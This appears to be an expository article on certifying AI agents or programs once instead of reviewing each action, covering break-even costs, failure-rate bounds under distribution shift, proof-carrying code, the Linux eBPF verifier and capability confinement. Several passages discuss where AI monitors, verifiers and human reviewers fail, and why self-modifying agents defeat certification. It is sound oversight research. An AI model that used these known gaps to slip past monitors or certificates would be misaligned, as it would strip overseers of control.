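# Certifying AI agents or policies once instead of judging each of their actions

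## Why certify a policy instead of judging every action

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, moving money or steering a vehicle. To certify an agent is to examine its policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes, and, if it passes, to let it act within stated limits without asking approval for each step. The main alternative is per-action review, in which a person or a machine approves or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. People already use both arrangements. A company may require a second signature on every large payment, while a driver takes a test once and then doesn't need approval for each turn.

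### Ruling on every action

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) describes a governor, a program that must approve everything a powerful agent does. It receives the agent's past perceptions and actions along with the next proposed action, and allows that action only if it meets a fixed standard. The governor does not depend on how the agent works, and it keeps working when the agent learns. But it cannot evaluate some actions quickly. Evaluating them fully makes the agent wait, perhaps for longer than the task is worth, while forbidding them also blocks many harmless actions. Refusing a safe action, or a whole agent that is safe, is called a false rejection.

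The difficulty of this choice depends on what the controller has to check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates in microseconds to check whether the disclosure went out in time. Deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgement, and a language model acting as judge needs seconds and a paid call. An agent takes many actions per task, and several rules may apply to each, so the number of checks multiplies. The US Code of Federal Regulations contains more than a million binding restrictions, and thousands can apply to a single firm.

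Human reviewers are even slower. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) notes that it is inefficient for an operator to check every subgoal when the agent often forms new ones and most are harmless. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may act at superhuman speed and scale. Reviewers under that pressure may approve actions without properly checking them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely a formality when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time or the authority to intervene. Such approval doesn't slow or restrict the agent, but it gives little protection.

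In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes of simulated airline and retail customer service. In some of them, a verifier checked each proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision. The reviewed agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text in which model use is counted) as unreviewed ones. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. These figures need careful reading because the models were small (9 and 20 billion parameters) and the same model played agent and verifier. The system also let the last proposal through after three failed attempts in a turn. Some of the extra tokens went to a separate planning step, so review alone added fewer.

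A better model would improve those numbers, but some of the difficulty comes from judging every action. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) observe that a monitor checking one action cannot reason about later actions the agent has not yet generated. A monitor also cannot entirely avoid the choice between being slow and being restrictive. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no filter can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, and that limits on memory and running time make a perfect check possible but intractable in the worst case.

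### The parts of a certificate

A driving licence is an example of certifying a policy once. The driver's policy is how she turns what she sees on the road into steering and braking. The specification is the exact statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour, which here is the examiner's marking sheet. The examiner is the checker, the person, program or procedure that decides whether the evidence is good enough. The licence is the certificate, a checked claim that a given agent meets a given specification under given conditions.

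A certificate's envelope is easy to confuse with its certified distribution. The envelope is the set of conditions and permitted actions that the certificate covers. A driving licence, for example, may cover cars but not lorries, or only cars with automatic gearboxes. The certified distribution is the range and frequency of situations from which the evidence came, which for a driving test might be forty minutes of suburban streets on a dry weekday morning. The envelope is usually much wider. A licence permits motorway driving at night in snow, though the examiner saw the driver in none of those conditions. Licensing authorities can rely on long experience of how people who pass the test go on to drive, but an examiner of a new AI agent has no such record.

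In Jilk's formal version, a history is the sequence of everything the agent has done and perceived so far, and a policy P assigns an action to every history. The specification is a set G of good histories. The policy meets the specification if, for every history h in G and every perception x that might come next, adding the action P(h) and then x to h yields another history in G. Certifying a policy in this strict sense means establishing this beforehand for every history in G, whereas a governor has to check each history as it arises.

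Certifying a simple enough agent can be quick. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that takes a workflow drawn as a graph of steps and verifies that no path through it can violate the stated properties. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. But someone must have written down the whole workflow in advance, and most language-model agents make up their plans as they go.

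### The break-even point

Let C be the cost of certifying an agent, c the cost of reviewing one action, and r the cost per action of whatever checks remain after certification. Over N actions, review costs cN and certification costs C + rN. The two are equal at the break-even point

N* = C / (c − r),

and beyond it certification is cheaper, provided that r is less than c.

Suppose an agent issues refunds for a shop, and take these invented figures. A clerk's review costs $1.20 per refund, while certification costs $50,000 plus $0.20 per refund for logging and spot checks. Certification breaks even at N* = 50,000 / (1.20 − 0.20) = 50,000 refunds, which takes fifty days at a thousand a day. Over a year of 365,000 refunds, the shop would pay $438,000 for review or $123,000 under the certificate.

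The result is sensitive to r. If the remaining checks cost $1.10, the break-even point moves to 500,000 refunds. Some of these checks can be very cheap. An envelope monitor, for instance, checks during use whether the agent is still inside its envelope, but doesn't judge each action, much as a breath-test ignition lock tests whether the driver is sober, not how she drives. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes checks of this type that run before a task starts and add no cost per step. The system rejects an agent that is undocumented, has a changed definition, or is scheduled outside permitted hours.

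C depends on how low a failure rate the certificate must support. If an agent passes all of n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests, and a rate of one in a million takes about three million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) restates the classical result behind these numbers, that establishing a very small failure probability takes very many trials. If a person has to judge each test, a test takes about as much work as a review, so certification starts to save work only after the agent has acted at least as many times as it was tested.

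The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the certified agent wrongly pays 0.3% of refunds, the clerk would have wrongly paid 0.1%, and each wrong refund costs $200 (invented figures again), certification costs an extra $0.40 per action and the break-even point rises to about 83,000. Certification also saves money only if the agent reaches N* actions while the certificate still applies. A shop that handles 30,000 refunds a month and changes and recertifies its agent every month pays $56,000 a month, against $36,000 for review.

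### Three ways a certificate stops applying

The situations an agent meets in use can come to differ from those its certification covers, even if the agent stays the same. This is called distribution shift. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owners evaluated under assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions without changing the agent's model, strategy, tools or credentials. The test results are still accurate for the earlier market, and Shajari would call them valid evidence, but they are no longer applicable to the current one.

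The agent can change while the situations stay the same. A new model, prompt or tool makes a different agent, and a growing memory may too. The remedy is to recertify the agent by examining it again after the change. Jilk notes that this is a heavy burden when certification relies on a proof, because the developer must redo the proof after every change to the code, and the proof for a system that learns must allow for every history it might learn from. A fingerprint of the agent's definition detects some changes with little effort, but only in the parts it covers. Agents that rewrite themselves are even harder to certify. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can tell in general whether certified safety will survive the next self-modification.

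A certificate can also mislead because the specification was wrong from the start. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which language models translated planning problems from ordinary English into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, captured the intended meaning in 24.8% of cases, and the best specially trained model did so in 34.2%, although syntactic validity on the same benchmark reached 96.1%. Newer models may well do better, but a checker given a specification with correct syntax and the wrong meaning can pass an unsafe plan. Jilk illustrates the difficulty of specifying safety with the rule "never kill a human". A specification that lists weapons and poisons will always omit some method, and one that forbids causing a death still requires a definition of "cause", which is just as hard to specify.

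### How far a certified failure rate carries over

For a change of situations there is a simple bound. Write P for the certified distribution and Q for the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any one set of situations:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all sets A.

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Let F be the set of situations in which the agent fails. F is one of the sets A, so its probability cannot differ between P and Q by more than the distance, and

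Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

The failure rate in use is at most the certified failure rate plus the total variation distance between the distributions of situations in certification and in use. The same bound holds if the agent acts partly at random, except that the set of failures, F, then contains pairs of situation and outcome. If the certified rate is 0.1% and the distance is 5%, the failure rate in use is guaranteed only to be at most 5.1%, about fifty times the certified rate. The bound assumes that the agent and the specification haven't changed since certification.

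The bound is a worst case. Suppose that 95% of the situations in use follow the certified distribution and 5% are new, such as snow. An agent that always fails in snow has an overall failure rate of 5.095%, almost exactly the bound. An agent that fails in 2% of snowy situations has an overall rate of 0.195%, and one that fails no more often in snow than elsewhere stays at 0.1%. The distance between the distributions is the same in all three cases because it measures how much the situations have changed, regardless of how the agent handles them.

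Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a closely related theorem for classifiers in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009). Their measure of divergence is twice the total variation distance, so the same figures would give 10.1%, plus a term for any change in the correct answers. They objected that this divergence inflates the bound by counting differences that don't affect the classifier's errors, and that nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample when the distributions are arbitrary. An operator will therefore rarely know that the distance is 5%.

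A minimum for this distance is easier to find, because any single measured difference supplies one. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares two collections of requests from CLINC, a benchmark for virtual assistants. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. The distance between the two is therefore at least 11.9%, and no bound of this type could guarantee a failure rate below that. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the share of the system's accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting for the new mixture restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests, bringing back the restrictiveness that certification was meant to avoid.

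Test results alone cannot close this gap, however many there are. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow and whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Two cars could behave identically on clear roads, while in snow one drives safely and the other crashes. If each test has probability ε of including snow, m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the two cars then produce the same record. If ε is one in 10,000, a thousand tests miss snow about 90% of the time, and the tester needs roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it even once. If ε is zero, no number of tests can distinguish the safe car from the dangerous one.

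Testing can certify more when the test inputs come from the conditions of use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the chance that the next run produces a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound holds for inputs drawn from the deployment distribution, and the paper extends it to cases where the developer knows how testing differs from use. Without a sample of the conditions of use, or knowledge of how they differ from testing, the examiner needs an argument that covers untested situations.

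A proof is such an argument if its assumptions hold. The cases therefore begin with programs that carry a proof of their own safety, then move on to systems certified on the basis of tests and records of use. The last cases cover agents more capable than their examiner and the proposal to require safety proofs even from them.

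## Programs that carry a proof of their own safety

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code running inside it can read or overwrite almost anything in the computer's memory. Applications still have good reason to install small programs there, because the kernel handles incoming data first. A network monitor, for instance, may install a packet filter, a short routine that checks each packet arriving from the network and decides whether the monitor receives it. A packet filter is about the simplest possible agent. It has only two actions, passing a packet on or withholding it, and its code is its whole policy. But the kernel's owner may not know who wrote that code, and one bad memory access could crash the machine.

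One defence is to check every memory access as the filter runs, which is per-action review at the level of single machine instructions. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed examining the code once instead. Their method, proof-carrying code, requires whoever supplies a program to attach a mathematical proof that it is safe. The kernel checks the proof when it loads the program, then runs the program with no added checks.

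### The specification and the proof

The kernel's designers first publish a specification, which Necula and Lee call a safety policy. It includes a procedure that turns any program into a safety predicate, a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. The policy also lists the rules of inference that a proof may use and gives a precondition, a statement about memory and the processor's registers (small internal stores that each hold one number) that must be true whenever the kernel calls the program.

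Necula and Lee define "safe" using an imaginary processor. It works like the DEC Alpha, the processor they used in their experiments, except that it tests every address before reading or writing there, and gets stuck if the program isn't allowed that access. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The imaginary processor in effect reviews each action, and the proof establishes in advance that every action would pass. The tests are then unnecessary, so the program behaves the same way on the real Alpha, which doesn't make them.

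The producer computes the program's safety predicate, proves it, and sends the machine code with the proof. The kernel recomputes the predicate from the code it receives, then checks that the proof uses only the published rules and proves the recomputed predicate.

### A seven-instruction example

Suppose the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each running process. Each entry has an eight-byte tag and an eight-byte data word. A process may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel lets a process install code that works on its entry, and calls that code with the tag's address in register r0.

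Write M[a] for the content of memory at address a. The precondition is then

0 ≤ r0 < 2^64, and readable(r0), and readable(r0 + 8), and (if M[r0] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8)).

Necula and Lee's program adds 1 to the data word if the process is allowed to change it. They made it reuse a register and load data early to show that such optimisations don't hinder a proof. For each instruction, the last column of the table gives what must be true for the program to run safely from there to the end.

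| | Instruction | Effect | Requirement from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | put the data word's address in r1 | readable(r0 + 8), readable(r0 + 8 − 8), and if M[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | load the data word into r0 | readable(r0 + 8), readable(r1 − 8), and if M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | load the tag into r2 | readable(r1 − 8), and if M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
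| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add 1 to the data | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | go to 7 if the tag is 0 | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | write the data back | writable(r1) |
| 7 | RET (labelled L1) | return to the kernel | none |

The producer fills in this column from the bottom up. Returning is always safe, so instruction 7 adds no requirement. Instruction 6 writes to the address in r1, so that address must be writable. Instruction 5 skips the write when the tag in r2 is zero, so the requirement now applies only if r2 is not zero. Instruction 4 changes r0, which isn't in the requirement, so the requirement stays the same. Instruction 3 loads the tag into r2 from address r1 − 8, so that address must be readable, and its content replaces r2 in the requirement. Instruction 2 adds the requirement that address r0 + 8 be readable. Instruction 1 sets r1 to r0 +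 8, so r0 + 8 replaces r1 throughout.

The safety predicate is the claim that, for all register values and all memory contents, the precondition implies the requirement in the top row. The first part of the requirement, readable(r0 + 8), is included in the precondition. The second part follows because the precondition also includes readable(r0), and r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. The third part applies when M[r0 + 8 − 8] is not zero. This value is the tag, so r0 + 8 is writable by the last clause of the precondition.

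Simplifying r0 + 8 − 8 to r0 requires a rule because arithmetic on the Alpha wraps around at 2^64. The published rule allows this step only for a number that fits in a register, and the precondition's first clause guarantees that r0 does.

If someone intercepts the program and deletes instruction 5, the program writes to the data word regardless of the tag. The predicate that the kernel recomputes then requires r0 + 8 to be writable unconditionally. The attached proof doesn't establish that, and nobody can supply one that does, because the claim doesn't follow from the precondition. If the intruder instead changes instruction 4 to add 1,000 rather than 1, the predicate stays the same and the kernel loads the altered program. The program still meets the safety specification, because it writes only where it is allowed to, but it no longer does what its author intended. A digital signature would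 catch this change. However, Necula and Lee point out that a signature establishes only where code came from, and an author can sign an unsafe program.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

The kernel checks a proof by confirming that each step follows by one of the rules. Necula and Lee encode proofs so that this amounts to type-checking, the routine test a compiler uses to confirm, for example, that a program doesn't multiply a number by a piece of text. Their checker is about five pages of C code, and programmers who distrust it can write their own. It validated the proof for the seven-instruction program in 1.4 milliseconds.

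No such procedure exists for finding a proof, and in general the problem is undecidable. Necula and Lee's automatic prover, which they call a toy, sometimes stopped until a programmer supplied a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. Loops are harder still because each one needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write these by hand, including for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum of packet headers. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard version in the kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to validate.

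If the producer of a safe program cannot find a proof, the kernel refuses the program, which is a false rejection. The producer can then add a run-time check at the point that is hard to prove safe, which makes the proof easier but the program slower. This brings back per-action review, but only where the producer could not prove safety without it. Necula and Lee never needed such checks for their packet filters.

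### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters, of 8, 15, 47 and 28 instructions. The simplest accepts every Internet Protocol packet. Filter 4, for which they report break-even points, accepts TCP packets addressed to a given port. TCP is the protocol used for most web pages and email. The specification lets a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. The precondition includes a packet length of at least 64 bytes, the minimum on an Ethernet network.

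The prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help. The kernel validated each filter once, which took 0.78, 1.07, 2.35 and 1.71 milliseconds respectively. Necula and Lee then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The proof-carrying filters were faster in every case than filters kept safe by three other methods. The Berkeley Packet Filter, or BPF, interprets a filter's instructions one at a time and checks them as it goes. Modula-3 is a programming language whose compiler adds bounds checks unless it can show they are unnecessary. Software fault isolation inserts checks on memory operations into the machine code itself.

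For Filter 4, the chart of running times gives about 0.17 microseconds per packet with proof-carrying code and 0.23 with software fault isolation. In the break-even formula, the cost of certifying is the validation time of 1,710 microseconds, and the saving per action is the difference in running time:

N* = 1,710 / (0.23 − 0.17) = 28,500 packets.

Necula and Lee report a break-even point of 28,000 packets. Their network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so the program made up the time spent checking its proof in about half a minute. The same calculation gives break-even points of about 10,700 packets against Modula-3 and 1,100 against BPF, near the published 10,500 and 1,200.

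These figures include only the kernel's validation time, because the producer runs the proof search. The last two columns below add five seconds of search to that time. A ten-second search would double the values in those columns.

| Alternative to proof-carrying code | Time per packet (µs) | Break-even reported, validation only | Break-even with 5 s of proof search | Time to reach it at 1,000 packets a second |
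|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPF interpreter | 1.71 | 1,200 packets | 3.2 million packets | 54 minutes |
| Modula-3 | 0.33 | 10,500 packets | 31 million packets | 8.7 hours |
| Software fault isolation | 0.23 | 28,000 packets | 83 million packets | 23 hours |

A producer needs only one search per filter, however many machines install it. Divided among a thousand machines, a five-second search adds five milliseconds to each, and the break-even point against software fault isolation falls to about 112,000 packets per machine, or less than two minutes of traffic. If the filter also takes an hour of a programmer's time, and that hour is counted as only an hour of machine time, a single machine would have to process 60 billion packets to save as much time, which would take nearly two years on that network.

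The comparison with software fault isolation is the most informative of the three, because Necula and Lee used the same hand-written code and only added the checks. The tenfold advantage over BPF is mostly due to BPF interpreting instructions, which is slow, and the Modula-3 filters weren't hand-tuned. The comparison with software fault isolation still isn't exact, because the filters with inserted checks could read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory around the packet, a looser specification than the others had to meet. The difference is also only 0.06 microseconds, so rounding alone could put the calculated break-even point anywhere from roughly 24,000 to 34,000 packets.

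### What the theorem leaves out

The method's safety theorem applies to any program whose safety predicate has a proof under the published rules. If such a program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, it never gets stuck on the imaginary processor, meaning that every state it reaches either is a proper end of the program or has a next step.

The theorem gives a far stronger guarantee under distribution shift than any test result. It covers every packet that satisfies the precondition, including kinds that nobody has recorded. No such packet belongs to F, the set of failing situations in the bound on carried-over failure rates, so F has probability zero under any distribution that produces only packets that satisfy the precondition.

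The theorem applies only to states that satisfy the precondition. A filter may read the 57th through 64th bytes of a packet without checking the packet's length, and its proof will still be valid because the precondition includes a minimum packet length of 64 bytes. If a faulty network driver delivered a 40-byte packet, the certified filter would read past the packet's end. The assumption also accounts for some of the filter's speed. Necula and Lee explain that they had no way to tell the Modula-3 compiler that packets are at least 64 bytes long, which is the main reason it kept many of its checks.

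The theorem also doesn't rule out harms that the specification omits. A filter that ignores every packet is safe by this specification, even though a security monitor relying on it would receive no packets. An endless loop also satisfies the theorem, since each state in it has a next step. The packet filters can't contain such loops because backward jumps are banned, but the checksum routine needed a loop, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it finishes.

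The imaginary processor may also differ from the real one in ways that matter. Necula and Lee left out caches, timing and interrupts because a complete model of the Alpha would have been too complex to trust. In their model, memory changes only when the program writes to it. If an interrupt on a real machine let other kernel code set the tag to zero between instructions 3 and 6 of the example, the program would write to a data word that had just become read-only, and its proof would still be valid. The rules of inference, the checker and the procedure that computes the predicate could also contain mistakes, although the theorem assumes that they don't.

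### The eBPF verifier

Linux now checks small programs once, when they are loaded, on a very large scale. Its extended Berkeley Packet Filter, or eBPF, grew out of the interpreted filters that Necula and Lee measured, and developers use it for networking, monitoring and security. When someone loads an eBPF program, the kernel's verifier analyses it. If the program passes, Linux normally translates it into machine code and runs it whenever the relevant event occurs.

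The usual verifier receives no proof, so it has to work out why a program is safe, within strict limits on time and memory. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, a talk proposal for a conference of Linux developers, Fink (2026) explains that this design means the kernel doesn't have to trust the compiler or any other outside program. Fink also notes that the compiler may already have information showing that a loop is safe, but because it can't pass this information on, the verifier must rediscover it or reject the program.

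The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and records facts about each register, chiefly its range of possible values and which of its bits are certain. It doesn't record how the value in one register depends on the value in another. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects for this reason. The program writes a record of u bytes into an 800-byte buffer, where u can be anything from 0 to 800, and then writes a second record of at most 800 − u bytes directly after it. The second record can never extend past byte u + (800 − u) = 800. However, the verifier records only that the second record's starting point and length each lie between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives an end point anywhere from 0 to 1,600, so it rejects the program.

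It is hard to know how often the verifier rejects safe programs. For *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports from question sites, software projects and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. In 191 of them, the program had a real bug. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and developers fixed the problem in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). The environment cases mostly involved wrong settings, so at most 30 of the 235, or 13%, look like safe programs that the verifier wrongly rejected. That isn't the rate for eBPF programs in general, because people report the rejections that puzzle them and fix the rest without reporting them.

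A false rejection can take far more of a developer's time than the analysis itself. Zheng and colleagues found that 47% of the rejections they studied returned the same generic error code, and that a single error message could have as many as nine causes. A developer therefore can't easily tell a false rejection from a real bug, and may rewrite a program that was already safe.

### Proofs for programs that the verifier rejects

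Hao Sun and Zhendong Su brought proofs back into the kernel to handle these cases, using a method described in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), a paper at the operating systems conference SOSP. Sun (2025) then submitted the code to the kernel's developers with a letter headed *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. The verifier works as before until it reaches an operation that it can't show to be safe. It then traces back through the instructions that led there and records exactly what they compute. From this it builds a statement that the program reaches the operation and the safety check fails. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that this statement contradicts itself. If the kernel's proof checker accepts the proof, the verifier continues with the more precise information.

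For the 800-byte buffer, the statement to disprove is that u lies between 0 and 800 and u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. Cai and colleagues reproduce the proof that this is impossible, which has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest cancel u to get 800 > 800, which is a contradiction.

With these proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and even the largest took at most about three seconds to check. The checker adds about 5,000 lines of code to the kernel, while solvers of the type that finds the proofs have more than 500,000 lines. As in the 1996 design, the kernel itself constructs the statement to be proved, so an attacker can't get a program accepted by proving some other statement.

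Sun and Su's method requires proofs only where the verifier's analysis falls short, which keeps the proofs manageable. Cai and colleagues report that ExoBPF, an earlier project, also tried to supply proofs for eBPF programs, but ExoBPF's developers ended it after the proofs turned out to be very large. Necula and Lee had named proof size as a possible obstacle, although their own proofs were only about three times as long as the code.

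### Errors in the checker

A false rejection wastes effort, but a false acceptance lets an unsafe program run in the kernel. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) built a tool called Veritas that compares the verifier's decisions with those of an independent oracle. They found 13 bugs in the verifier. Some were severe enough to let a program gain privileges or leak information, while others mainly frustrated developers. The severe bugs differ from distribution shift because they can make a certificate false even when the program, the specification and the conditions of use are all exactly as certified.

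One reason Sun gives for adopting a small proof checker is that it should be easier to get right than a large verifier. In theory the checker needs only two rules of inference, but it has 50 because the extra rules make proofs shorter. Sun argues that this adds little complexity, since the rules are independent and a developer can understand or add one without considering the rest.

That is a good argument about maintenance but a weaker one about safety. The checker is only as reliable as its worst rule, because if even one rule permits a false conclusion, a proof can use it to reach a contradiction, and from a contradiction the other rules can derive anything. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker too. Some rules were unsound, some steps passed unchecked, and other bugs came from missing tests or mishandled memory. At least one unsound rule was true of ordinary integers but false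 of machine numbers, which wrap around when they grow too large. Necula and Lee had guarded against the same mistake in their rule for r0 + 8 − 8. Cai and colleagues confirmed that a kernel with the faulty checker accepted forged certificates.

Sun had tested the checker on benchmark programs and on proofs from a standard solver, and tools that look for memory errors had found none. But the checker exists to catch invalid proofs, and a solver that works properly produces valid ones, so an attacker could choose inputs unlike those tested.

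Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the statement in question is contradictory. They also proved that Keel doesn't mishandle memory and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. On 1,588 compiled program files from real projects, kernels with the old and the new checker reached the same verdict every time, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362, so the bugs had made no difference to ordinary use. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that the old checker had wrongly rejected. Both checkers took 12 to 13 microseconds on 98.6% of certificates. On the rest, which were larger, Keel's median time was 55 microseconds and the old checker's was 110.

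The part of the proof showing that the C code matches its mathematical description runs to 52,398 lines, and the part bounding its use of time and memory takes another 12,863. Cai and colleagues developed these proofs with two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They didn't need to trust either tool, because Lean checks every proof, just as users of Necula and Lee's kernel didn't need to trust the producer of a filter. Making proofs easier to write reduces the effort of certifying, which lowers the break-even point. Keel's guarantee still depends on the part of the verifier that constructs the statements, the formal descriptions of machine arithmetic and of the kernel's functions, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

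### Harms beyond the verifier's specification

Many of eBPF's security problems arise after the verifier has finished. In *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), Chen, Ming and colleagues combined records of kernel repairs, automated bug reports and public lists of vulnerabilities. They found the largest share of problems in the runtime, where accepted programs call kernel functions and share data with other parts of the system. Typical runtime failures involve the timing of simultaneous operations, or one part of the kernel discarding an object that another is still using. The verifier and the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code each accounted for a smaller share. If the compiler makes an error, the code that runs differs from the code the verifier examined. These shares cover only known problems and may partly reflect where people and tools have looked. For example, in an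 older kernel that Chen and colleagues studied closely, most of the problems found by a widely used automatic tester belonged to a narrow group of runtime failures.

Programs can also do the wrong thing without breaking any rule the verifier enforces. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that translates eBPF programs into Rust, a language with a stricter compiler. Using the language model Claude Opus 4.6, the system found and fixed nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted, and the programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. Across 115 programs, it also found 137 places where a program called a kernel function and didn't check the result. Some of the gaps in the verifier's checks are deliberate. For example, the verifier relaxes one of its memory rules for privileged monitoring programs, and a program that uses this exception meets the specification even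 if it then reports wrong data.

Fink and colleagues are building a prototype that returns more fully to the 1996 design. An outside program supplies the loop invariants and the steps of the proof, and the kernel only checks them. So far the prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs, including some with loops. Early results suggest that checking performs particularly well on larger programs. Fink calls the shared specification a central design problem. Necula and Lee's packet filters could only read two areas of memory and write to one, but a specification for eBPF has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and every resource that it may hold, and it has to change whenever the kernel does. A proof made for an older specification may then no longer match what the kernel requires. If the kernel rejects it, the producer has to prove the unchanged program safe again.

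## Limiting what an agent can reach instead of predicting what it will do

Necula and Lee's proofs covered every instruction in a short program. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, whose policy depends on billions of learned numbers. An overseer can instead certify what the agent can reach, without examining its policy. For example, a program with no way to send data out can't leak a secret, whatever its code does.

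### Capabilities

On most computers, a program asks for a file by name, and the operating system checks whether the user who started the program may open it. A game can therefore read its user's tax returns. In a capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and grants its use. The kernel keeps the capabilities, so a program can't invent one by guessing a name. Norm Hardy, who designed the capability system KeyKOS, summed up the idea as "don't separate designation from authority", a maxim that the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) explains.

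Shapiro (2004) points out that ordinary systems already contain something similar. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to that file and carries permission to read it, or to read and write it. Jonathan Shapiro's own system, EROS, is a redesign of KeyKOS in which programs can reach things only through capabilities, so an overseer can find the limits of a program's reach by following its capabilities.

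### Testing a program's reach when it starts

KeyKOS went into production use in 1983 and originally served applications on Tymnet, a commercial computer network (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*). One customer of such a network might sell a tax program that another wants to run on confidential accounts. The seller would want to keep the code private, and the buyer would want to be sure the program can't send the accounts to the seller.

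A patent by Hardy (1986), *Computer security system*, describes a mechanism for such cases, called a factory. The seller installs the program in a factory with the capabilities it needs, then seals the factory. After that, the seller holds only a requestor key, the kind of key a buyer uses to start the program in a new compartment. Before supplying any data, the buyer can ask whether the factory contains capabilities outside a set the buyer accepts. Under the patent's claims, this test ignores "sensory" capabilities, which only allow reading. If the test finds no other capabilities outside the accepted set, the buyer knows, without seeing the program's code, that the program has no channel to the seller.

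The EROS version of the factory is the constructor. A capability passes the constructor's test if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it gives no way to change anything, either directly or through what it leads to
- it starts another program whose constructor passes the same test
- the buyer has approved it.

Suppose the tax program comes with capabilities for a table of tax rates, a currency converter and the seller's error log. The table passes if it is read-only, and the converter passes if its own constructor does. The log fails because the program could write the accounts into it, so the program doesn't count as confined unless the buyer approves the log. A read-only folder could still contain a capability for a writable file. EROS prevents this by making any capability that a program fetches through a "weak" capability read-only and weak too, according to lecture notes from UNSW's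 *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002).

Shapiro (2005) explained on a developers' mailing list that when EROS creates a program, it can compute whether the program will be confined. The work depends on the number of capabilities, not on the length of the code. One test is enough because a running program can gain a capability only through one it already holds. If none of its initial capabilities lets it write to the outside, no action it takes can obtain one that does.

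Yee, Shapiro and Mark Miller argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that capability systems can confine a program, contrary to what critics believed. A program can pass copies of its capabilities to others, but only if it has a connection to the recipient, and that connection is itself a capability that the test would have found.

### What the EROS proof assumes

Shapiro and Samuel Weber made the argument rigorous in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). They built a mathematical model of capability systems like EROS and proved that if a program passes the test when the system creates it, it stays confined through every sequence of operations in the model.

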